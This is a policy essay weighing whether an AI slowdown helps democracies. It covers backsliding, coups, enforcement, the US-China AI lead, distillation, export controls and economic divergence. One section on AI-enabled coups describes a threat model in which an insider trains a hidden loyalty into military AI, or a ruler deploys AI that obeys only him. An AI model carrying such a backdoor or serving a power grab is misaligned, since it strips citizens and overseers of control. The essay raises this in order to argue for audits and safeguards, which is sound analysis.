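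Failed democracies can recover, however, and the balance of power depends most on whether the United States is a democracy when superintelligence arrives. If American democracy had a 2% yearly chance of failing and, once it had failed, a 10% yearly chance of recovering, there would be a 12% chance that it was no longer a democracy after ten years, compared with 18% if recovery were impossible. Suppose a fast transition would put this chance at 3%, and that the United States has an even chance of gaining a decisive strategic advantage on either path. The extra 9 points on the slow path would then add about 4.5 points to A, the probability of authoritarian dominance, which is a substantial disadvantage of going slowly. A joint programme that made a decisive advantage for anyone less likely would reduce it.

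China could also become a democracy, which would help the democratic side about as much as the failure of American democracy would hurt it. But a rate of 1% a year is probably too high for China. It has been a closed autocracy for the past 50 years, and better surveillance may make such governments harder to remove. At present rates, then, if the transition takes longer, the US is more likely to stop being a democracy in the extra time than China is to become one.

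### If states stop needing their citizens

These rates come from a world in which governments depend on their people. Workers produce the wealth that the state taxes, and they can strike. Soldiers and officials can refuse orders. One influential explanation for the spread of democracy is that rulers gave people the vote largely because they needed people's work, taxes and military service. Britain extended the vote to all men over 21 and to many women in 1918, after four years of mass mobilisation. The United States lowered the voting age to 18 in 1971, when it was drafting 18-year-olds to fight in Vietnam.

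If AI systems could do nearly all jobs, including those of soldiers and police, a government could fund and defend itself without most of its citizens. Citizens might still vote, but a ruler who ignored the result would have less to fear. Oil states offer a partial precedent. Kuwait, Qatar, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates get much of their revenue from oil and gas, which take few workers to produce, and all four are closed autocracies. Kuwait's emir suspended parliament in 2024.

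Norway is a counterexample, with a great deal of oil and one of the highest democracy scores in the world. Unlike the Gulf monarchies, it was a democracy with strong courts and parties before it found oil. This suggests that institutions can survive the loss of citizens' bargaining power if they are already strong. It is only weak evidence, since Norway still needs nurses, teachers, soldiers and tax inspectors, and a fully automated state might not. The historical argument is also disputed, because people have won the vote for other reasons, including changing moral beliefs and competition between parties for new supporters.

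Even if the argument is right, it does not clearly favour going fast or slow. Citizens lose their bargaining power because AI becomes more capable, so a slowdown postpones that loss. But a slowdown may also lengthen the period in which AI does much of the work and democratic institutions have not yet adapted. If a fast transition passes through this period in two years, with a 5% chance each year that democracy fails, the total risk is about 10%. If a slow transition takes eight years at the same yearly risk, the total is about 34%. For the slow transition to be no riskier than the fast one, the country would have to use the extra time to cut the yearly risk to about 1.3%.

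The calculation changes if the danger comes from the speed of the change. Mass unemployment within two years might well be more dangerous than the same unemployment spread over eight, because voters and legislators would have too little time to respond. Then the yearly risk on the slow path would start out lower, and less of the reduction would have to come from deliberate reform. Slowing down before AI can replace most workers, rather than after, would also help, because citizens would still have their leverage during the extra years.

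### AI-enabled coups

Democracy could also end suddenly. Tom Davidson, the Forethought researcher who compared human with AI takeover, and his colleagues have described several ways AI could help a small group seize power. A head of government could replace officials and soldiers with AI systems that obey only him. Someone inside an AI company could train a hidden loyalty into models that the armed forces later adopt. Or a few people could keep the best systems to themselves and use them to out-plan and out-hack anyone who might stop them.

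All of these remove the need for cooperation, and many coups today fail because people refuse to cooperate. In December 2024 the South Korean president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Some commanders did not carry out orders to drag legislators out, and the legislators voted to end martial law within hours. South Korea remains a liberal democracy. If the troops had been machines that obeyed the president without question, the vote might not have taken place.

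Staffing also constrains less violent takeovers. Nord and colleagues note that more than 300,000 employees left the US federal government in 2025, as the administration cut jobs and removed people it thought disloyal. A president who does this today loses people who know how to run the government, but with capable AI he could immediately replace them with systems that would never leak, resign or object.

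One could object that this is speculative, since recent military coups have mostly happened in poor countries with weak institutions, such as Burkina Faso and Niger, and no wealthy, long-established democracy has lost power to its army in decades. A coup in Washington is unlikely at present. But the past failure rate of rich democracies provides little evidence about the risk once AI can do the work of soldiers, because that rate stayed low when coups needed soldiers' cooperation, and AI would remove that need.

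Speed has a clearer effect here than it had on bargaining power. A coup by this route needs either a large gap between the plotters' AI and everyone else's, or the rapid adoption of systems that nobody has checked properly. A fast race makes both more likely. A slowdown probably lowers the risk on balance, because it gives rival companies time to catch up and auditors time to look for hidden loyalties. But a slowdown that put all frontier AI in one government project would give whoever controlled the project the gap that a coup needs, so it would be safer to have several licensed developers watching one another.

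### Whether enforcing a slowdown breeds authoritarian rule

Many critics worry more about the slowdown itself. Somebody has to stop people from building forbidden AI, and a government that can inspect any computer and halt any research project could use those powers for other purposes. Emergency powers also tend to outlast the emergency, which in this case would itself last a decade or more.

This worry grows with time because researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable AI with less compute. Enforcement is easy at first, since training frontier AI takes huge data centres that few organisations own. But if a dangerous system takes 100,000 chips today and the requirement halves each year, about 100 chips will be enough in ten years. A regime that began by inspecting a few dozen sites would have to watch thousands of companies and universities, and perhaps eventually private homes.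 Limiting the research that produces these improvements would slow this, but it would mean policing what scientists may study and publish, which is more intrusive than counting chips.

Democracies already license nuclear reactors, inspect chemical plants and ground unsafe aircraft without ceasing to be democracies. Governments that dismantle democracy mostly use other tools. Of the 44 autocratising countries, 32 have increased media censorship and 30 have stepped up repression of civil society. Inspecting data centres involves neither, so the danger to democracy is greatest where enforcement affects speech, as a ban on publishing AI research would, or where it gives officials discretion they can use to punish companies for political reasons.

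Executive discretion is already a problem in the United States. The administration's influence over model releases rests on an unpublished arrangement, and Congress, which should oversee such arrangements, has become weaker. The score for legislative checks on the American executive fell from 0.86 to 0.61 in 2025, its lowest level in over a century. Trump signed 225 executive orders that year, while Congress passed 49 laws, almost all on minor matters. Giving the president broad new powers over the AI industry would be riskier than giving them to an executive in a country with a stronger legislature, though a Congress willing to investigate the president would reduce that risk.

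How much power governments need to enforce a slowdown depends on the kind of slowdown. A democracies-only slowdown could exempt the government's own projects, which would leave the state with better AI than anyone else in the country. In a joint slowdown, the rival government would have a strong reason to insist that inspectors visit those projects too. For the same reason, though, each side might demand more intrusive checks on the other's private sector. China's government already has most of the powers it would need, so new powers would mainly change democratic states.

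Enforcement can still be compatible with democracy, but these concerns favour narrow rules for a slowdown. A law could set the compute limits, require a court order for searches beyond licensed data centres, and expire every few years unless the legislature renewed it. These safeguards become weaker as AI development needs less compute, which is a reason to plan for a slowdown of limited length.

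### What democracies could do with the time

The best argument that time helps democracy is that a longer transition gives voters more elections in which to respond. An 18-month intelligence explosion might begin and end under one government, before voters could react. A ten-year transition would include at least two American presidential elections and five elections to the House of Representatives.

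Past reversals suggest that this matters. Nord and colleagues report that about 70% of the episodes of autocratisation in the current worldwide wave were later reversed, usually around the end of the first electoral cycle. Brazil turned around after its 2022 election and Poland after its 2023 election, both before democracy had broken down. The 70% figure and the 15 breakdowns among 28 democracies mentioned above can both be true because they measure different things: a reversal can come after a breakdown, and it need not restore everything that was lost. Zambia became a democracy again in 2022 but no longer counted as one by 2025. Poland is still less democratic than it was in 2015.

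A long transition also allows time to create safeguards that do not yet exist. Legislatures could require that military AI refuse plainly illegal orders, that no single official be able to change the instructions that government AI systems follow, and that independent experts test models for hidden loyalties before the state uses them. They could also give citizens a legal claim on the income from automated production while citizens still have the leverage to demand it. Most of these safeguards would take years to write, test and put into practice, and a fast race would probably leave all of them unfinished.

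Whether democracies would do this is much less certain. The number of autocratising countries has risen from 12 to 44 in twenty years, even though democracies had plenty of time to act and did not have to deal with superintelligence. A slowdown with no programme of reform would expose the United States to more years of ordinary political risk and bring little benefit. A slowdown that produced even a few of these safeguards early could offset that risk, because they would also protect against a seizure of power when superintelligence arrived.

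## The AI lead when only democracies slow down

If American companies slow down and Chinese companies don't, the American lead shrinks. How quickly it shrinks depends on its size today and on how much of China's progress comes from following American work. A follower that learns from the leader also slows somewhat when the leader does, so a seven-month lead could last well over seven months.

### How large the lead is

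The research group Epoch AI combines the results of many AI tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. On this index every frontier model since 2023 has been American, and Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, with a range of 4 to 14 months. This gap is the time since American models first reached the level that Chinese models have now. For example, the Chinese company DeepSeek released its V3.2 model in December 2025 with a score of 144.6, a level that OpenAI's o3 had already passed in April with 146.8. The margin of error on DeepSeek's score runs from 141 to 147, which is about half a year of progress, so a change of a month or two in the gap is within the margin of error.

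The time China will need to reach today's frontier is the more useful number for judging a slowdown. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 calls this the forward-looking gap and notes that it is harder to estimate because it depends on future compute and talent.

More recent estimates of the backward-looking gap mostly lie between four and nine months. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* reports that tests by CAISI, a US government centre, put DeepSeek's V4 Pro eight months behind and found the gap widening, although an independent index showed it holding steady. NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found the gap narrowing on cyber tasks, with Chinese open-weight models four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. By late November, Tom's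 Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026) was reporting that the gap might grow to nine months, because Chinese companies were losing access to American chips and models.

All these estimates date models by their public release, which probably understates the lead. Anthropic and OpenAI often use their best models internally for months before selling them, while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly. ChinaTalk adds two months for this, based on the author's personal judgment, which brings its estimate of the lead to about nine months.

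Since a slowdown uses up time, the American lead is better measured in months than as a percentage gap in scores. Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows* quotes the finding of Stanford University's 2026 AI Index that the performance gap has "effectively closed", with the best American model only 2.7% ahead in March 2026. But a small percentage gap can amount to many months. On Epoch's index, the best American model at the end of 2025 scored 154.0 and the best Chinese one about 145.3, a difference of only 6%. American models had passed the lower score in April, seven months before they reached the higher one. Percentages also depend on where a scale starts, and on easy tests all good models score about the same.

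### What the lead would be without American help

The measured gap reflects what Chinese companies achieve while American companies advance at full speed. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) argue that we should ask what the gap would be if the United States slowed down. They divide Chinese capability into a part that comes from China's own chips, talent and data, and a part that comes from the United States.

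The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, has estimated the size of the second part. ChinaTalk describes the calculation, which has three steps:

1. The leading American companies have about 16 times as much AI compute as the Chinese ones, even counting the compute that Chinese companies rent abroad.
2. Judging by how AI capabilities have grown with compute in the past, this advantage alone should give a lead of about 13 months. Sixteen is four doublings, so each doubling of the compute ratio is worth about 3.25 months.
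3. Chinese companies win back about 6.5 months through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one.

If R is the compute ratio and X is the number of months that China gains from American models, then

lead = 3.25 × log₂(R) − X

With R = 16 and X = 6.5, the lead is 6.5 months, close to what Epoch measured. The careers and research group 80,000 Hours compares the benefit of distillation to giving Chinese companies four times as many chips. The formula gives the same answer, since four times as many chips is two doublings, which are worth 6.5 months. The lead is not very sensitive to R. If the compute ratio were 10 instead of 16, the lead from compute alone would be about 11 months.

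X is much less certain, although Chinese companies do distil a lot. Anthropic counted more than 180 million messages to its models from five Chinese firms in five months, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*. In the same article, Saif Khan, a researcher in Washington, says he thinks the gap could almost double without distillation. Evidence in Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) suggests that distillation lets a company reach a given level with several times less compute, but the savings vary enormously between tests. ChinaTalk thinks X is somewhat above 6.5 months, because followers also copy proven research ideas, buy last season's training data cheaply and sometimes steal secrets.

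Beren (2026), in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, disagrees. He accepts that distillation helps but denies that it is the main driver of Chinese progress, and he doesn't think losing access to American models would slow Chinese companies much. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* takes a middle position, arguing that distillation helps Chinese companies catch up faster but that the known campaigns against Anthropic had very mixed results.

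If Beren is right, something else must explain how Chinese companies with so few chips stay within seven months of the frontier. They might be better at research, but Epoch AI considers this unlikely because finding better algorithms takes many experiments, and experiments take compute. The national totals may instead exaggerate the difference in compute between the best projects. AI Futures Project's *Why America wins* points out that both countries divide their chips among many companies and uses. If the best Chinese project had a quarter of its American rival's compute, that difference alone would explain a lead of 6.5 months, and X could be close to zero. This matters for a slowdown because the part of Chinese progress that does not depend on American models will continue when American companies slow down.

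### Why a follower slows down too

The Hindustan Times article compares China to a water-skier behind a speedboat, who may briefly go faster than the boat but can't overtake it. In a simple model of this, Chinese companies always recover half of the gap that their own resources would leave, as IFP's figures suggest. China would then progress at the average of the American speed and the speed it could manage alone.

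If American companies stopped completely and only China remained free to advance at the normal rate, Chinese progress would still fall to half its normal speed. The 6.5-month gap would then take 13 months to close, twice the measured lead. If American companies went at half speed instead, Chinese companies would go at three-quarters speed.

ChinaTalk considers two kinds of American policy. The first limits the inputs to AI development, such as how much compute companies may use or how far they may automate AI research. ChinaTalk expects this to reduce the lead substantially but probably not eliminate it. Each step up in capability takes several times more compute than the last, so a large cut in compute delays progress less than one might expect. If American companies had to halve the compute they spend on frontier development, R would fall from 16 to 8 and American progress would slip by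 3.25 months. The lead would shrink by the same amount if China were unaffected. If China recovers half of any gap, its progress would slip too, and the lead would shrink by only about 1.6 months.

That calculation assumes a limit set as a percentage. A fixed ceiling on compute would put the lead at greater risk, since Chinese companies could keep adding chips until they reached that ceiling.

In the second case, companies keep developing at full speed but hold new models back longer for safety testing. Governments may well combine this delay with a slowdown, though it is not itself a slowdown in the sense used here. ChinaTalk's example is an extra delay of six months. Chinese companies would then have to learn from models that are six months older, so the true gap would probably not shrink and might grow. In the simple model it grows from 6.5 to 9.5 months. But the best American model on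 sale would be six months behind the best one inside the company, so the gap between public models would shrink to 3.5 months, and newspapers would wrongly report that China was catching up.

A release delay could therefore restore some of the lead lost to input limits. With compute halved and releases six months later, the true lead in the model is nearly eight months, longer than today's. The companies would lose revenue, though ChinaTalk doesn't expect all of it to go to Chinese competitors. A longer delay also leaves a few people with much better AI than everyone else for longer, which is one of the conditions for an AI-enabled coup.

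### When following stops helping

The half-speed result is an average. Chinese companies would not slow down as soon as American companies did, because they would still have months of existing American models and ideas to learn from. A leader is also easier to copy when it stands still, so they might close more than half of the gap and could come within a month or two of the frontier well before the 13 months were over. Overtaking would still take about 13 months, because they would have nobody to copy once they reached the frontier.

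Even near-parity could be harmful, because a close race would again put pressure on safety testing and American companies would want to end the slowdown early.

Copying has technical limits too. Smaller models absorb less from a stronger one, and models trained this way often do better on popular tests than in general use. Reasoning skills also depend on large-scale reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, and followers have to build the systems for this themselves. ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, has decided not to use distillation. Its founder, Zhang Yiming, told staff in July that copying could keep closing the gap but would hardly ever let them surpass the leader, and he acknowledged that the decision was setting ByteDance back. This is good evidence that X is above zero. It also shows that a rich Chinese company is willing to fall behind for a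 few months to become independent, and a long slowdown would give others time to do the same.

Recursive self-improvement could make following the leader much less useful. Epoch AI expects companies with more compute to run more AI researchers, which could widen the gap in capability even if the compute ratio stayed fixed. Without a slowdown, the American lead might therefore grow. Limits on automated AI research, which Amodei has proposed, would reduce that growth. Their effect should be measured against the larger lead that a fast race might have produced, which makes the loss greater than an estimate based on today's numbers. But the limits would also reduce the danger that most worries supporters of a slowdown, so this loss doesn't settle whether they are worthwhile.

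### Chinese chips and export controls

How fast China could advance alone depends mainly on chips. 80,000 Hours reports that the United States makes about 50 times as much AI computing power as China, and that by the end of next year about two-thirds of China's AI compute will come from American chips that Chinese companies have bought, smuggled or rented abroad. If China lost all of these chips, it would have about a third as much compute, so R would triple and the lead from compute alone would grow by about five months. The actual gain would be smaller, because export controls can't remove chips already in China.

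Chinese chips won't fill the gap soon. Anthropic, which lobbies for tighter controls, cites an analysis in which Huawei produces 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. According to Tom's Hardware, Huawei's upcoming Ascend 950DT can do 2 quadrillion low-precision operations per second, while Nvidia's Rubin R200 can do 50 quadrillion. China also can't make enough fast memory. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* adds that the software for Chinese chips is unreliable and poorly documented, so Chinese developers will prefer Western chips for at least the next few years.

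Enforcement seems to work when governments attempt it. After the United States threatened to restrict chip shipments to Malaysia, Malaysia began requiring export permits, and Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80%. In November, after the United States tightened its rules on renting chips, Reuters reported that the Chinese developer Zhipu had postponed releases for lack of compute.

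Export controls are likely to weaken over time. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) concludes that they have slowed China substantially but are not an absolute barrier. Epoch AI thinks the gap is unlikely to narrow much in the next two or three years and is unsure about later years. CEPA's *America's AI advantage depends on competition and compute* expects China to reach advanced AI within a few years whatever the United States does. If Chinese chip production reduced R from 16 to 4 during a ten-year transition, half of the lead from compute would disappear. Export controls can therefore help with a slowdown of a year or two, but a ten-year plan shouldn't rely on them.

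Amodei wants to stop distillation as well as restrict chips. In the simple model, cutting off distillation immediately raises the lead from 6.5 to 13 months. But it doesn't change the date at which China would overtake a leader that had stopped, because that date depends on what China can do alone. It may even bring the date forward, if Chinese companies respond by investing more in their own research. Chip controls push the date back, so they do more to allow a slowdown. Preventing distillation still helps by keeping China further behind in the meantime.

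### How many months can democracies spend?

Amodei's rule that democracies can't slow down by more than their lead limits the total delay, not how long the slowdown lasts. The delay is the number of months of progress that American companies give up. At half speed, they give up one month of progress every two months, so the slowdown can last twice as long as the lead. The table shows how long China would take to draw level if it could keep up the normal pace alone.

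| American speed | If following gives China nothing (lead of 7 months) | If China recovers half the gap (13 months behind alone) |
|---|---|---|
| Complete stop | 7 months | 13 months |
| Half the normal speed | 14 months | 26 months |
| Three-quarters of the normal speed | 28 months | 52 months |

A careful government would let American companies resume with three months of the lead left, because training a new frontier model takes about that long. This allows a delay of four months on the pessimistic estimate and ten on the optimistic one. The optimistic estimate is more plausible, since there is fairly good evidence that Chinese progress depends partly on American models, but anyone who starts a slowdown should check along the way whether Chinese progress is in fact slowing.

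A slowdown by democracies alone can be worthwhile, because a few extra months of safety work just before a dangerous step could considerably lower the risk of loss of control. But it can't produce a long transition. It would delay superintelligence by 13 months at most, from 2030 to 2031 in Plan A's scenario. To delay it until 2040 without losing the lead, the United States would have to hold back China's progress by almost nine years, and no estimate suggests that export controls could do that. A decade-long transition requires Chinese companies to slow down too, which in practice means a joint programme.

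Even a short slowdown requires people to believe that the lead is large enough, and Qian doubts that they ever will. She argues that whatever the tests show, Americans keep finding reasons to think China is about to win, such as its talent, electricity and data, or how widely people use Chinese models. She counters that 87 of 100 leading Chinese-born AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019 were still at American institutions in 2025. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but electricity is of little use for AI without chips. And companies in both countries train on largely the same internet data. She concludes that the fear is mostly psychological.

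Some of the anxiety is reasonable, though, because the measured gap has been as small as four months, and a few months could matter far more than they do now if an intelligence explosion began. A cautious government might therefore want a larger lead than the average estimate suggests.

To keep this caution from postponing a slowdown forever, governments could decide in advance how large a lead they require. Congress could, for example, allow a slowdown to continue as long as independent testers found Chinese models at least three months behind the best American ones, including unreleased models. People could disagree about whether three months is enough, but officials who won't accept any lead as sufficient are objecting to slowing down at all, and a larger lead would not change their minds.

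## Economic strength: growth, industry and population

An AI lead of a few months can grow into a larger advantage. Better AI may make a country's economy bigger, and a richer country can buy more chips and build more factories, which lets it develop better AI still. How large the advantage becomes depends on how fast economies grow once AI does much of the work, and on how quickly the follower can copy the leader.

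### From an AI lead to an economic lead

Two economies that grow at the same rate keep the same relative size, however fast they grow, but a difference in rates compounds. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) gives the example of an America that grows by 150% a year with the help of AI and a China that grows by 100%. The American economy multiplies by 2.5 each year and the Chinese one by 2, so the ratio between them rises by a quarter every year and reaches about nine times its starting value after ten years. At ordinary growth rates, such as 4.5% and 2% a year, the faster-growing country gains only 27% on the other in ten years.

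An AI lead can also open a gap between countries that end up growing equally fast, because one of them starts earlier. Suppose that AI good enough to run factories and build robots makes an economy double every D months, and that one country has such AI L months before its rival. If we ignore the rival's ordinary growth in the meantime, the leader's relative size rises by a factor of

2^(L / D)

A seven-month lead, about the measured American lead today, would let the leader grow 50% relative to its rival if the doubling time is one year, and 128-fold if it is one month. In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Davidson estimates that factories and machines would double about once a year soon after AI could do all human work, though he now thinks much faster doubling is more plausible than he first believed.

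A joint slowdown that left the lead at seven months but held growth to one doubling every three years would cut the leader's gain from 50% to 14%. A slowdown by democracies alone shortens their lead instead, and if China moved ahead, it would get the gain.

### When a lead feeds on itself

The formula assumes that the gap stops growing once the follower has the same technology. Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report for the think tank RAND, asks when it would keep growing. A decisive economic advantage, in this sense, is a lead that widens by itself until nothing the follower can realistically do will close it. The model has a leader and a follower, and tracks the gap between them in three quantities:

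- Technology (x) is how good each side's AI is.
- Deployment (z) is how much of the economy's work AI does.
- Accumulated hardware and capital are the data centres and chips that AI runs on, and the other machines and buildings that make workers productive.

Each gap is on a logarithmic scale, so zero means equality. The income gap is 0.3 times the capital gap plus 0.7 times the sum of the technology and deployment gaps.

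The simplest case is one where hardware is plentiful and any initial head start is over. Then

yearly change in x = βz − ax

yearly change in z = ρx − bz

Here a is the rate at which the follower catches up by copying technology, and b is the rate at which it catches up by adopting technology more widely. (Sytsma writes both with the opposite sign.) β measures how much companies learn from using AI at scale, and ρ measures how much improvements in AI increase its use. If a and b are both positive, the gaps close when a × b is greater than β × ρ and grow when it is smaller.

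Suppose *a* and *b* are both 0.2, so that each gap would halve in about three and a half years on its own. If *β* and *ρ* are both 0.1, the gaps close, because *ab* (0.04) is greater than *βρ* (0.01). If they are both 0.3, the leader pulls away, because *βρ* is then 0.09. In an intelligence explosion, *a* is negative because better AI improves itself faster than rivals can copy it, so the gap grows however weak the other links are.

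A shortage of hardware slows the leader at first, because it can't use more AI than its chips can run. But the shortage also gives the leader another way to pull ahead, since higher income buys more hardware, which allows more use, more learning and still higher income. If c is the rate at which the follower catches up in hardware and μ is how strongly income feeds hardware investment, the lead grows when β × μ is greater than a × (c − μ). With a and c both at 0.2, β must exceed 0.6 if μ is 0.05, but only 0.2 if μ is 0.1. Slow investment elsewhere in the economy mostly delays the outcome.

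Sytsma ran thousands of simulations with different parameter values. In about 20% of them, the lead faded. In 39% to 62%, depending on the length of the head start and the speed of investment, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years. In the rest, the lead lasted but averaged only about 30% after 20 years. The 100-fold cases took about ten years on average to reach that gap, and 96% of them included an intelligence explosion.

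These percentages are not real-world probabilities. Sytsma draws the self-improvement rate evenly from −0.3 to 0.5, so five out of every eight simulations contain an intelligence explosion by construction. The upper end of that range combines three guesses: that automated research makes software progress about four times as fast, that half of this progress matters for the economy, and that the follower cannot obtain a quarter of the speed-up. No data exist on β and ρ for AI of this kind. The model also assumes that AI can replace human workers completely and that people keep control of it. It is useful mainly for showing which quantities would have to be large.

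It also implies fairly clearly that a joint slowdown that prevented an intelligence explosion would remove most of the extreme gaps, and that followers could do more about those that remained. Whether AI improved itself mattered most. A longer head start made extreme gaps more common but hardly changed how often leads faded. In one test the follower waited until the leader was five times as rich, then restricted the leader's access to chips and slowed its expansion of hardware. With medium-strength restrictions, this prevented a 100-fold gap in 68% of the cases without an intelligence explosion but only 6% of the cases with one. Preventing an explosion would therefore benefit whichever side was behind, whether China or the democracies.

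### Whether one bloc could outgrow the rest

Davidson reaches a related conclusion by a different route. Economies have so far grown roughly exponentially, which preserves shares when rates are equal. AI that can do all human work might make growth speed up as an economy gets larger, because output could pay for more AI workers and robots, which would produce more output. In his illustration the growth rate is proportional to the size of the economy, so that

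Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

where Y₀ is output at the start and k sets the pace. Take two isolated economies of sizes 30 and 20, and let k be 0.001, so that they start by growing at 3% and 2% a year. After 20 years the larger one has gone from 1.5 times the size of the smaller to 2.25 times. After 30 years it is six times as large, and three years later about fifty times. Both economies follow the same rule, and the larger one wins only because it started larger.

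Trade changes which economies we should compare. If the United States made up 25% of the world economy and tried this alone, the other 75% could trade with one another and outgrow it. A country or bloc therefore needs more than half of world output. Davidson thinks the country that leads in AI could plausibly reach that share, since Britain's share rose eightfold during the industrial revolution. A group of countries might not need such a rise, because the United States and its treaty allies already have close to 60% of world output at market prices, although they have less than half at purchasing power parity.

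This threshold gives one way to measure how much a slow decade would weaken the allies. If they started with a 60% share and grew by 2% a year while everyone else grew by 4%, they would still have about 55% after ten years and would fall to half only after about twenty. So if market prices are the right measure and the alliance holds, ordinary growth during a ten-year transition would not by itself prevent the allies from outgrowing authoritarian states.

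Using that option would be difficult. No country makes everything it needs, and Davidson imagines that an abrupt end to trade might cut everyone's output to a third. He thinks a leading bloc might accept this because, with economies doubling every year or faster, it would soon recover. Copying is a more serious obstacle, because the leader has to discover new technology while followers can buy a robot, take it apart and learn how it works. American companies would also want to sell AI services to factory owners, most of whom are abroad. An American AI might teach German workers to build advanced robots in German factories, so the next generation of robots would start out in Germany. Stopping this would take a large and unpopular government effort, and Davidson is unsure whether it would succeed. He thinks the most likely version is an American-led bloc that extends today's chip controls to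 keep authoritarian countries behind.

A fast transition might make copying harder. In the LessWrong discussion of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, a commenter argues that if an intelligence explosion takes only a few months, leaks and spying will become rare, because AI systems will hold the secrets and no human employees will be left to bribe. Even a small country with a long enough head start could then outgrow everyone, unless others attacked it or cut off its trade. This argument is speculative, and someone could still steal copies of the AI systems themselves. But like the RAND model, it suggests that copying limits a leader more in a slow transition than in a fast one, because copying takes time.

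Davidson also describes how an economic lead could become permanent. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a bloc with 90% of world output might claim most of the solar system's energy before others could get there. Otherwise, followers could catch up once growth hit physical limits. If this is right, how economic power is distributed when large-scale use of space becomes possible may matter more than who was ahead ten years earlier.

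### Factories, electricity and robots

Software can spread around the world in a day, but machines have to be built. If physical production limits growth once AI can do most thinking, China starts in a strong position. In *America is Running the Wrong AI Race*, Klaassen and McDonald (2026) count about 105 million manufacturing workers in China and 13 million in the United States. In 2024 China generated over 10,000 terawatt-hours of electricity, more than the United States, the European Union and India combined. Its demand grew by about 600 terawatt-hours that year, compared with about 130 in the United States. Factories and robots can use that power without waiting for advanced chips.

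Robots show the same pattern. Chinese factories installed 354,000 industrial robots in 2025, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *China Installs 59 Percent of World's Industrial Robots* (2026). InfoCom's *Στα 5 εκατ. τα βιομηχανικά ρομπότ που λειτουργούσαν παγκοσμίως το 2025* (2026), which draws on the same annual survey, gives figures of about 38,500 for the United States, 36,000 for Japan, 30,000 for South Korea and just under 25,000 for Germany. China installed nine times as many as the United States, but only 2.7 times as many as these four democracies together. The federation expects the Chinese market to grow by 5% to 10% a year until 2029, when it would reach between 430,000 and 520,000 robots a year.

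China is less automated than these totals suggest. The federation's latest figures, reproduced in Hernández Dalas's *U.S. robotics industry saw double-digit growth in 2025, says IFR* (2026), put its robot density at 166 per 10,000 factory workers, behind the United States and far behind Germany (449) and Japan (446). Klaassen and McDonald write that China has overtaken Germany and Japan on this measure, but the figure of 166 is more believable. IFR's *China Tops World Record of 2 Million Factory Robots* (2025) gives a stock of 2,027,000, which is about 193 robots per 10,000 workers if there are 105 million workers.

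The current number of robots may not matter much, because most industrial robots repeat a few fixed movements and could not replace a whole workforce. Which country could quickly build hundreds of millions of better ones matters more. Chinese brands already supply 55% of the robots that Chinese factories install, and the suppliers of motors, batteries and sensors are close by. The United States would depend more on allies such as Japan and Germany, and on better AI to design and run the machines.

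More time could help either side. A chip factory takes 2.5 to 6.5 years to build and a data centre 1.25 to 5.5 years, according to the construction records Sytsma uses. In a two-year race, each country would have to rely mostly on its existing strengths, which are chips for America and factories for China. Over ten years, each could try to fill its gap. JPMorganChase concludes in *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026) that the United States is still ahead overall but that China is gaining in the areas where gains are hardest to reverse, and it expects China's energy advantage to keep growing. This is a bank's qualitative judgement, but it is a reason to doubt that democracies would use a slow decade better than China unless they made a deliberate effort to build.

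### Ageing and slower growth

Population trends favour the United States, at least while economies need human workers. China's statistics office reported a population of about 1.405 billion at the end of 2025, 3.39 million fewer than a year earlier, and it has fallen every year since 2022. The political scientist Michael Beckley said in an interview with Tufts Now that Chinese debt is above 300% of GDP and rising, that China depends on imported oil and food, and that its consumers are too poor to buy what its factories make. The United States also has heavy debts and slow productivity growth, but it has so far attracted enough immigrants to keep its population from shrinking.

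Ten years is a short time for population to change the balance, though. China's working-age population will probably fall by between 0.5% and 1% a year over the next decade. If labour accounts for 70% of output, as in Sytsma's model, a yearly fall of 0.7% cuts annual growth by about half a percentage point, leaving the economy about 5% smaller after ten years than it would otherwise have been. Japan, South Korea, Germany and Italy are ageing too, so the advantage belongs more to the United States than to democracies in general. The effect would be much larger over thirty years, but few proposed slowdowns would last that long.

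AI that replaces labour further weakens the effect of a shrinking workforce. If AI systems did the work of nine people for every human worker, a 10% fall in the number of human workers would reduce total labour by only 1%. A shrinking workforce also gives Chinese companies a stronger reason to automate, and the robotics federation expects labour shortages to increase demand for robots there. Once AI can do most jobs, China's ageing population may mainly mean higher pension and health costs, which a fast-growing economy could afford.

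China's growth may also be slower than officially reported. The economist Luis Martínez compared countries' official growth with how much brighter they became at night in satellite images. For the same increase in light, autocracies reported more growth than democracies, and he estimates that they overstate yearly growth by about 35%. Applying this correction to China's official 5% for 2025 would give 3.7%. At that rate, the economy would grow by 44% over ten years instead of 63%. The correction is an average across autocracies, and economists disagree about China's figures. The research firm Rhodium Group put growth in 2024 at 2.4% to 2.8%, about half the official rate, while others think the official figures are roughly right.

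Overstating China's growth makes waiting look worse for democracies than it is. If China grows by 3% a year and the United States by 2%, China gains about 10% on the United States in a decade, compared with 34% if the official Chinese figure of 5% is correct. But figures for robots don't depend on official GDP, and figures for electricity depend on it much less, so doubts about Chinese growth do little to weaken the case that China is ahead in physical production.

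### Spreading AI through the economy

All of this assumes that countries can put AI to use. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* that great powers have gained economic leadership by spreading a general technology across many industries more effectively than their rivals, even when they did not invent it or dominate its most glamorous sector. Germany led in chemicals around 1900, but the United States gained more from the new machine industries because it trained large numbers of ordinary mechanical engineers. Japan did very well in consumer electronics and memory chips in the 1980s but did not overtake the United States, which spread computing more widely.

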